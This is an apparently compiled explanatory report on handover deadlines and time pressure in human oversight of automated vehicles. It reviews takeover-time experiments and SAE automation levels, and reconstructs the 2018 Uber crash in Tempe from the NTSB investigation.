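# Handover deadlines and time pressure in human oversight of autonomous AI systems

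## What is a handover, and what does its deadline have to cover?

A handover is the transfer of control from an autonomous system to a person. It happens when the system reaches the limit of what it can handle or the person decides to step in, and the person often has little time to take over. Most of the research is about cars that can steer, brake and accelerate on their own for long stretches before the driver has to take the wheel again.

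A car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat reads. Roadworks have closed the lane ahead and the system cannot find a way round them, so it sounds an alarm for the person to take over. The closure is 7 seconds away, which is about 194 metres at that speed.

The alarm is a takeover request (UN and British rules call it a transition demand). The 7 seconds are the time budget, which runs from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope. Suppose the person looks up, puts the book down and presses the brake 3 seconds after the alarm. Those 3 seconds are the takeover time, which ends at the first deliberate control input. The remaining 4 seconds are the buffer, in which the person has to understand the situation and act on it. Seven seconds is realistic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable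 Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that it was a common budget in experiments with distracted drivers.

Whether the person may read depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task under defined conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway. The person becomes a fallback user, who may look away but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within its operating limits, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

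The car in the example is a Level 3 car, which may sometimes manage a safe stop alone but cannot guarantee one. An interview in SAE International's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gives the case of a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder to pull onto. The person is needed for cases like this. SAE's definitions require only that a Level 3 system keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the person to take over. They don't specify an exact time, so others have to set it.

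### Three clocks

The phrase "seven seconds to take over" conflates three quantities with different causes: the time until harm, which in a car depends on distance and speed; how long the system can keep control, which depends on what has gone wrong with it; and how long the person needs to take over.

In the lane closure, the time to harm and the system's ability to drive run out together, because the system can hold its lane right up to the cones. Often one runs out before the other. In one of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car, and the system issues a request and drives on for several seconds while slowing down. The road ahead may be empty, so harm may be a long way off, but the system can drive for only those few seconds. In another example, a tyre bursts and the car immediately handles very badly. Slowing down while waiting for the person to respond is an easy way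 to lengthen the time to harm, and it helps even when the person responds no faster.

How long the person needs is harder to determine, partly because researchers disagree on when a handover ends. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when the driver fully understands the traffic again. Most studies measure only up to the sufficient handover. Liang and colleagues measure up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers commonly define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel. By either measure, a driver who has begun to steer or brake counts as having taken over, even if they have not yet seen the lorry in the next lane.

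The buffer has to make up the difference, and it is usually the larger part of the budget. Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from ten experiments that recommended a time budget. The experiments differed in speed, task and criterion of success, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, a designer who set the deadline at the time people take to begin steering or braking would leave out most of the time it has to cover.

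A handover succeeds if

detection time + alert time + takeover time + time for the action to take effect < time to harm

with everything counted from the moment the hazard comes within range of the sensors. Detection time is what the system needs to recognise that it has a problem it cannot solve. Alert time runs from that recognition until the takeover request reaches the person. The last term on the left covers whatever lies between the first input and safety, including a first input that was wrong and needs correcting. There is a companion condition: the takeover time must also be shorter than the time budget, or for a moment nobody is driving.

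Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its sensors reach 250 metres, a distance it covers in 9 seconds. If the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car stops in 77 metres. At 100 km/h it would cover those 77 metres in 2.8 seconds, so braking uses up 2.8 of the 9 seconds.

| Invented figures, in seconds | Prompt detection | Late detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1.5 | 4.0 |
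| Alert time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takeover time | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Braking | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Time to harm | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Margin | 1.2 | −1.3 |

If the car detects the closure promptly, the request comes 7 seconds before the closure, as in the opening example, and the car stops with 1.2 seconds to spare. If it detects the closure late, for example because of spray on the road or a van in the way, the request comes 4.5 seconds before. The driver responds just as fast, but starts to brake 42 metres from the closure and hits it at about 68 km/h. With the same braking, the driver would have had to respond in less than 1.7 seconds to avoid the crash.

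Detection and alerting come before the person's response, so any delay in them leaves the person less time to act. After such a crash, someone who looked only at the driver's behaviour would see late braking and might miss the 2.5 seconds lost before the alarm.

The condition holds for any system that a person must take over or stop, but the time to harm is harder to work out for systems other than cars. A car's time to harm can be calculated by dividing distance by speed. There may be no such calculation for a chemical process, or for a software agent that is moving money or deleting files, and the deadline then rests on an estimate that could be badly off.

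### Four situations

Some handovers are planned. For example, a car whose system works only on motorways must return control before the exit. Wintersberger and colleagues call these transitions scheduled, and complain that researchers have neglected them in favour of emergencies. The exit is already on the system's map, so no time is lost detecting the need for a handover, and the designer can choose the notice period almost freely. The notice can still be too long, because a driver who hears the request too early may ignore it and take over at a time of their own choosing.

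The system makes an urgent request, like the one for the closed lane, when it encounters something it did not predict. The time budget is then the time left after detection and alerting.

A system can also fail without any request, and then the person has to notice. SAE expects a Level 3 fallback user to respond to a burst tyre whether or not an alarm sounds, because anyone in the seat would feel the car pull to one side, but not to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. The standard calls this kind of awareness receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as people can hear a fire alarm without watching it. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), includes "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" in its short description of Level 3. An obstacle that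 the sensors have missed is neither an alert nor an evident malfunction, so a Level 3 user has no duty to look out for it.

A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and respond to hazards without waiting for a request from the system. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the car failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. That finding is consistent with the driver's duty at Level 2, but the crash also shows how demanding that duty is, since no system can issue a request about an obstacle it has not detected. Many people now drive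 cars with these systems. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* cites a figure from China's industry ministry that puts the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent.

The remaining situation is the override, in which the person decides, without being asked, to correct or stop a system that may be working as designed. In one of SAE's examples, a car parks itself while its driver stands outside and holds down a button on the key fob. A dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go of the button, and the car stops. At Levels 2 and 3, the system must disengage immediately when the person wants control. At Level 4 it may delay, so the manufacturer partly decides how soon an override takes effect.

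The system announces a deadline only for the planned handover and the urgent request. A silent failure or a dog behind the car also has a time to harm, but the person must estimate it without the system's help, and the detection time in the condition is then how long the person takes to notice the problem.

### Why supervision makes people slower

A supervisor tends to respond more slowly than a driver, despite having nothing else to do. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers ran normal operations and human operators stood by for abnormal conditions.

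She argues that operators lose manual skill when they stop using it, starting with fine timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an unpractised one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. An operator who has watched a reliable controller for years may therefore be a beginner again when it fails, and the job is likely to need more skill than usual at that point because something is wrong with the process.

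The operator also needs to understand the present state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once does so with much less understanding of the process. Such a person is "out of the loop", meaning that they have stopped following the task closely and must rebuild an understanding of it before they can act well.

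Asking operators to watch more closely does little to help. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

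Bainbridge's paper is short and reasons from other people's studies, and some of its points fit cars better than others. Most people who own a Level 3 car still drive it by hand for part of every trip, so their skills should fade less than a plant operator's. A road also takes less time to understand than a refinery. The point about knowing the current state of the system carries over best, because a fallback user who has been reading knows nothing about the traffic behind and has only seconds to find out, whereas Bainbridge's operators took a quarter of an hour. The limit on attention applies most strongly at Level 2, where the driver's whole task is to watch a system that nearly always works.

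### When nobody responds

Every deadline will sometimes pass without a response. The person may be asleep or ill, or may need longer than the designer allowed. The system's timeout default is what it does when this happens. Without one, a deadline determines only when the person is late, and the car in the example either drives into the roadworks or disengages just before reaching them.

For Level 3 cars, SAE International describes a default called a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle comes to a controlled stop in its path if the fallback user still has not responded long after the request. SAE treats this as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system. The separation makes sense, since the function must also work when a fault has completely disabled the driving system. More capable systems can carry out a fuller minimal risk manoeuvre, such as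 steering to the shoulder, parking and switching on the hazard lights. Regulators have been reluctant to prescribe the details. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal in the UN's work on automated driving under which the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary with the situation and the system.

The default also takes time, so the person's deadline comes earlier. If the car in the example brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it must start braking 2.8 seconds before it would otherwise reach the closure. The person therefore has 4.2 seconds of the nominal 7 between the alarm and the start of braking. A more careful default, with gentler braking and a lane change, would start sooner and leave the person less time.

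So the choice of default decides much of what the deadline is for. Bainbridge thought the machine should shut the process down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and where no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the plant at all. The choice is harder when stopping is dangerous or impossible. A car that halts in a fast lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something has to keep flying it.

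## How long do people need to take back control of a vehicle?

In most experiments, the average driver starts to steer or brake roughly 2 to 4 seconds after a takeover request. That would be just fast enough for the driver approaching the lane closure, who has 4.2 seconds before the car must start braking by itself. But slower drivers may miss that deadline, and a driver who has started to steer may need another half a minute to hold the car steady in its lane.

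### What the reviews found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. Liang and colleagues report that these means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 cases, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Because each mean is taken over a group of drivers, the times of individual drivers must vary more widely than the means do.

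A spread this wide could come from real differences between situations or merely from differences between laboratories, so Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where the simulator and instructions stay the same. They looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses more of the data but does not control for other differences between laboratories. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combined the two approaches. In all three analyses, drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task such as reading, and when they had already been through a takeover earlier in the experiment. Drivers also respond faster to a request with a sound or vibration than to a purely visual one.

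Liang and colleagues sorted the findings of the 100 articles they reviewed instead of pooling them. They counted 23 factors that affect takeover time, including drowsiness, workload and situation awareness, and found no consensus on a single figure for all situations. The factors depend on one another, so researchers struggle to isolate any one of them. Still, the review tabulates individual experiments by Körber and colleagues (2016), Li and colleagues (2018) and Yoon and colleagues (2019) that give an idea of how large the effects are.

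| What differs | Experiment | Mean takeover time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Light, medium or dense traffic (younger drivers, no other task) | Körber | 2.58, 3.32, 3.52 |
| No task or a phone conversation (younger drivers, light traffic) | Körber | 2.58, 2.76 |
| Younger or older drivers (dense traffic, no other task) | Körber | 3.52, 3.41 |
| Younger or older drivers (light traffic, reading) | Li | 3.61, 4.33 |
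| Visual alert, sound, or both (phone conversation) | Yoon | 2.56, 2.32, 2.11 |

Traffic had the largest effect in Körber's experiment. Medium traffic, with 10 to 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane, added about three quarters of a second to the takeover time, and dense traffic added little more. A likely reason is that drivers with vehicles beside them have to look before they steer. The phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds. In Yoon's experiment, adding a sound to the visual alert shortened the takeover time by nearly half a second, but adding vibration as a third signal did not shorten it further. The standard deviation in most of these groups was about 1 second or more, so drivers in the same group differed by more than the group averages did.

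The findings on age are mixed. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Körber found a consistent effect, but Li's older drivers were 0.7 seconds slower than the younger ones. Körber's drivers faced an urgent hazard, while Li's had plenty of time and were reading, so older drivers may be slower only when they have time to spare. Two experiments are too few to settle this. Older people who volunteer for a driving experiment may be fitter than others their age, which would hide some of the effect of age.

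### Five seconds or seven

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much two extra seconds to take over would help a distracted driver. They put 32 BMW employees, whose average age was 27.6, in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. They told participants that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it signalled them to take over. They also gave participants a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console.

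After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in the participant's lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, 5 seconds before the car would reach the crash for half of the participants and 7 seconds before for the other half. They could brake or move into the middle lane, which was free. A comparison group drove the same road by hand and met the same crash without any alarm. Gold and colleagues excluded four people from the automated group because the accident itself had caught their attention, which left 15 people with 5 seconds and 13 with 7 seconds.

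| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, in seconds | 2.06 | 3.10 |
| First deliberate steering, in seconds | 2.27 | 3.65 |
| First input of either kind, in seconds | 2.10 | 2.89 |
| Time left after the first input, in seconds | 2.90 | 4.11 |
| Peak acceleration, in metres per second squared | 6.81 | 5.67 |
| Peak acceleration of the manual drivers | 2.89 | 1.78 |

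Drivers given 7 seconds started to act 0.8 seconds later than those given 5, which left them 1.2 more seconds to act. They also steered round the crash more often, while the 5-second group relied more on braking. Three people in the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision.

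Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time react faster but generally worse. The evidence that they react worse is weaker than it looks, because peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two time budgets. The conclusion is based mainly on unnecessary stops, swerves and missed mirror checks in two small groups. The difference from manual drivers is much clearer, although there were only 13 of them. Drivers who took over from the automation accelerated two to three times as hard as manual drivers, counting braking and sideways forces together. Even those with 7 seconds accelerated harder than manual drivers with 5, so the extra time did not make up for having been out of the loop.

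In their experiment, Gold and colleagues also found no significant difference between holding the tablet and using the fixed screen, whereas Zhang and colleagues' pooled data showed that handheld devices slow people down. The experiment had only 28 drivers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Drivers with no deadline

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied routine handovers, in which nothing on the road forces the driver to hurry. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator travelled at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took back control when prompted. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more.

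Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier experiments. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues summarise the comparison in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, reporting that the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take back control without time pressure than with it, depending on what else the driver is doing.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to take over sooner, since a driver with no hazard ahead can finish reading a paragraph and fold up the newspaper before responding. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the ability to take over and the motivation to do so, and most experiments measure a mixture of the two. When a hazard is 5 seconds away, nearly everyone hurries, so the results are closer to what people are able to do. Those results are much less useful for predicting what people will do after an ordinary request.

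A time budget taken from emergency experiments may be wrong for routine handovers. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports Eriksson and Stanton's warning that drivers who get only 7 seconds for a routine handover may swerve or brake harshly. Such manoeuvres may be necessary to avoid a crash in an emergency, but they create a new danger on a clear road.

### Less time makes people faster

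Other studies support Gold's result. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, analysed 36 simulator studies and found that takeover time rises with the time budget. In one of the clearest examples in Liang's review, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively.

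The effect is not universal, and it seems to level off. Clark and Feng (2017) found slightly faster responses with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, and drivers took about 2 to 3 seconds throughout. People who hear an alarm and can see a reason for it apparently don't delay just because they have more time.

Where the effect does occur, observed response times can mislead anyone who uses them to set a deadline. Suppose a manufacturer gives drivers 7 seconds, sees that they respond in 2.9, and cuts the time to 5. The drivers now respond in 2.1 seconds, as Gold's did. These faster responses don't show that 5 seconds is enough, because the drivers sped up in response to having less time and may have skipped the mirror check to do it. Finding out whether it is enough also requires measuring how well they controlled the car.

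The same problem can arise outside cars, for example when a company times how fast its staff approve or stop a software agent's actions and sets the deadline from those times. The figures in seconds may not apply there, though, because braking is a habit that drivers practise for years and a good first response to many hazards. A person supervising a chemical plant or a software agent may have no first response that is as quick and safe.

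### The slowest drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, but none can be equally far below the average because times can't be negative. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how many drivers would miss a given deadline.

The older drivers in Li's experiment took a mean of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, half of them would respond within 4.0 seconds, about 1 in 12 would need more than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 100 would need more than 10. These drivers were in no hurry, and a closer hazard would have made at least some of them respond faster. But a budget of 7 seconds could still be too short for a noticeable share of drivers, even though it is well above the mean.

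Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time are highly correlated. Whatever slows the average driver therefore also tends to increase the variation in takeover times, and the slowest drivers are likely to lose more time than the average driver does. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers who ran the newspaper experiment advised designers to look at the whole range of times for this reason.

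### After the first input

Papers use "takeover time" to mean different things. All the times given so far end when the driver deliberately uses the wheel or pedals, but some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button to start manual driving. Liang and colleagues excluded studies that didn't use their definition, partly because the time to this kind of physical readiness hardly changes between scenarios and may be mostly reflex. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) uses "takeover time" for the period between the driver's taking control and the collision, which is close to what others call the buffer.

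Drivers may also fail to follow up on their first input. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent a collision.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed 37 people aged 28 to 67, who drove on a motorway at 70 mph in a simulator at the University of Leeds. In one drive, the automation switched off at regular intervals, after six minutes. In another, it switched off when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. In both, the automation could come back on after a minute of manual driving. For each 5-second slot of that minute, the researchers measured how much the car wandered in its lane and how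 much of the driver's gaze stayed on the centre of the road.

In both drives, the drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane. After about the first 10 seconds, their steering and gaze were steadier in the drive with regular switch-offs. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, their attention to the road rose sharply between 15 and 20 seconds and then fell until about 40 seconds.

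Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to expectation, because drivers could anticipate the regular switch-offs. However, their design cannot fully separate expectation from distraction, since the other kind of switch-off always happened when drivers were looking away from the road. The participants had also taken part in two earlier studies on the same simulator, so newcomers might have needed longer. Unsettled steering for 35 to 40 seconds does not mean the car was in danger for that long. In the drive with regular switch-offs, the standard deviation of the car's lane position was about a quarter of a metre, which is harmless in an empty lane but riskier beside a lorry.

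*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* gives a shorter time for steering. The researchers compared successive two-second windows and found that steering kept changing significantly until the window that began at 8 seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing between the last two windows, which began at 10 and 12 seconds. The difference from Merat's result probably has much to do with the measures, since steering wheel movement can settle before the car's path does. Even the shorter time exceeds the 6 seconds' notice that drivers had on average in the earlier experiments the paper reviews, so many would reach the hazard while their steering was still settling.

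Longer notice helps with some parts of driving more than others. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of a routine handover. The drivers could not take over early, so the researchers could separate the effect of the notice from the effect of when each driver chose to take over. In the minute after the handover, drivers given 50 seconds controlled their speed better and showed a more suitable awareness of the traffic. Their basic visual search patterns were the same with either length of notice.

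Playing a game on a tablet beforehand also made speed control and awareness worse. But in the first 10 seconds, drivers who had played the game kept their lane better than those who had not, which is unexpected and may be due to chance, since the sample was small. The results fit earlier work by Damböck and colleagues (2012), summarised by Pampel and colleagues, in which drivers could keep a car in its lane well enough after 4 seconds' notice but changed lanes in better time before a closure when they had 8. Drivers hold a lane without thinking about it, but to choose a gap or a speed they need to know where the other cars are, which takes longer to find out.

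### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of these figures come from simulator experiments, which probably make people faster than they would be in their own cars. Participants know they are in a driving experiment and usually know that a request to take over will come. Soares and colleagues found that almost all the studies began with a practice drive, and Zhang's analysis shows that even one earlier takeover makes people quicker. The owner of a Level 3 car may go months without an urgent request and then get one without any practice beforehand.

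The periods of automation are also short. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, while automation ran for about 6 minutes at a time in Merat's study and about 14 in Gold's. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) object that such tests end before drivers can become tired, bored or complacent, according to Visual Expert, a website on human factors. The averages therefore largely exclude people who have been dozing in the second hour of a motorway journey, who may be the slowest of all to take back control.

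Results also depend on the equipment and the participants. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments with no secondary task and a basic simulator. Many of the studies used convenience samples, such as the BMW employees in Gold's study. Most experiments may instead exaggerate the delay that distraction causes, because they required participants to keep playing or reading, whereas a real driver can put the phone down when traffic gets heavier.

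Drivers in real cars have taken over faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues (2019) compiled from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's. But the drivers were probably the companies' test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and expect trouble.

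The average is also skewed toward the faster manufacturers. A simple average of four manufacturers' means within that range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so the 1.14-second average must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers. The slowest manufacturer accounted for at most about 14 per cent of the cases. The average therefore mostly describes one or a few fast groups of professionals, and a company that used it to set a deadline for ordinary owners would be far too optimistic.

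Newer road data cover ordinary drivers but a different kind of handover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, with video, pedal and steering data from 10 seconds before the system disengaged to 10 seconds after. The cars were fitted with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer the car or just log what the factory system does. Its users are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. Wang and Zhou removed turns, deliberate lane changes and stops at junctions, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was only staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

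These drivers usually took over without being asked, so there is usually no alarm from which to measure a takeover time. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to brake or steer before the system disengaged, so measuring from the disengagement would give a negative time. Most of the drivers evidently noticed for themselves that they needed to act.

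Even so, the danger often increased just after the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, and calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, the lowest value in the 5 seconds after disengagement was below the lowest value in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. These drivers had chosen when to take over, and most had a head start. A Level 3 user who looks up from a newspaper has neither advantage, and would probably need longer to stop the time to collision from falling.

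In some real cars, the takeover request comes too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping. On average, one sounded its request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Hardly anyone in any of the experiments responded that fast, so a driver of either car has to notice the drift without the alarm's help.

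Researchers have also tested takeover requests on real roads and test tracks, but Wang and Zhou describe those studies as small and scripted. Simulator figures remain the main guide to how long an ordinary owner of a Level 3 car would need to take back control when the alarm sounds after an hour of looking away, and they probably underestimate that time.

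## What goes wrong when a person has too little time?

A person who is short of time can miss the deadline, or meet it but make the wrong decision. Either failure may end in a crash, but their causes and remedies differ. The best evidence on people who acted too late comes from crash investigations. The evidence on bad decisions comes from experiments with AI advice and from two aircraft that American air-defence crews shot down by mistake in 2003.

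### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h. Its operator sat alone in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

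| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car drives on |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Car drives on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Car drives on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Car drives on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Car drives on |
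| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Car drives on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Car drives on |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | System recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 1 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
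| 0.02 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Operator turns the wheel |

The system tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the classification, so it could not work out which way the object was moving. As a result, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary while she was walking towards the car's lane.

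When the system finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was meant to take over during that second, but the car didn't signal to her that it had begun. Both at the start and at the end of the delay, avoiding the crash required harder braking than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

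The system therefore took 4.4 seconds after first detection to recognise the danger, then waited another 1.0 second to raise the alarm. Impact came 5.6 seconds after first detection, which left the operator 0.2 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon to have been responding to it, since even the fastest group in the takeover experiments averaged 0.69 seconds. She was probably reacting to what she saw when she looked up.

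An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would not have let her stop in time either. The car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed about 21 metres to stop under the hardest braking that police found possible at the site. A computer braking at full force at that moment might just have stopped in time, but a person would have had less than a tenth of a second to respond.

The Volvo had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own equipment switched on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations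 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

These are the manufacturer's simulations, and they assume that the sensors work perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided hitting it or slowed down considerably. The warning alone would have been much less reliable. Full braking takes about 1.1 of the 2.5 seconds, so the driver would have had 1.4 seconds to respond, about half the average takeover time in the experiments.

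### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was coming out of a bend when it first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. The investigators therefore measured the time available to the driver from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and she was 74 metres ahead. They calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

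That figure is a low estimate because the investigators subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop, even though a braking car covers less ground each second than one at full speed. Based on the distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds.

It is less certain that a driver would have seen her that early. The car's video shows her only in the last 2 seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. However, the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew someone would be there.

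While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet operators use to log events, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

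Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. So she could respond to a takeover request at an ordinary speed, even on a trip when she was often looking away. But to avoid hitting Herzberg, she had to notice the danger without a takeover request.

The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars. That person's main job was to record events, but they could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road.

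Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so it knew well before the crash that operators were being distracted.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

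In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Hazards in plain view

The Tempe crash involved a single, unusual prototype, but many more crashes involved Autopilot, the Level 2 system that ordinary Tesla owners use on public roads. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in 2021 because of crashes into emergency vehicles. In 2022 it widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot was making drivers worse at supervising the system.

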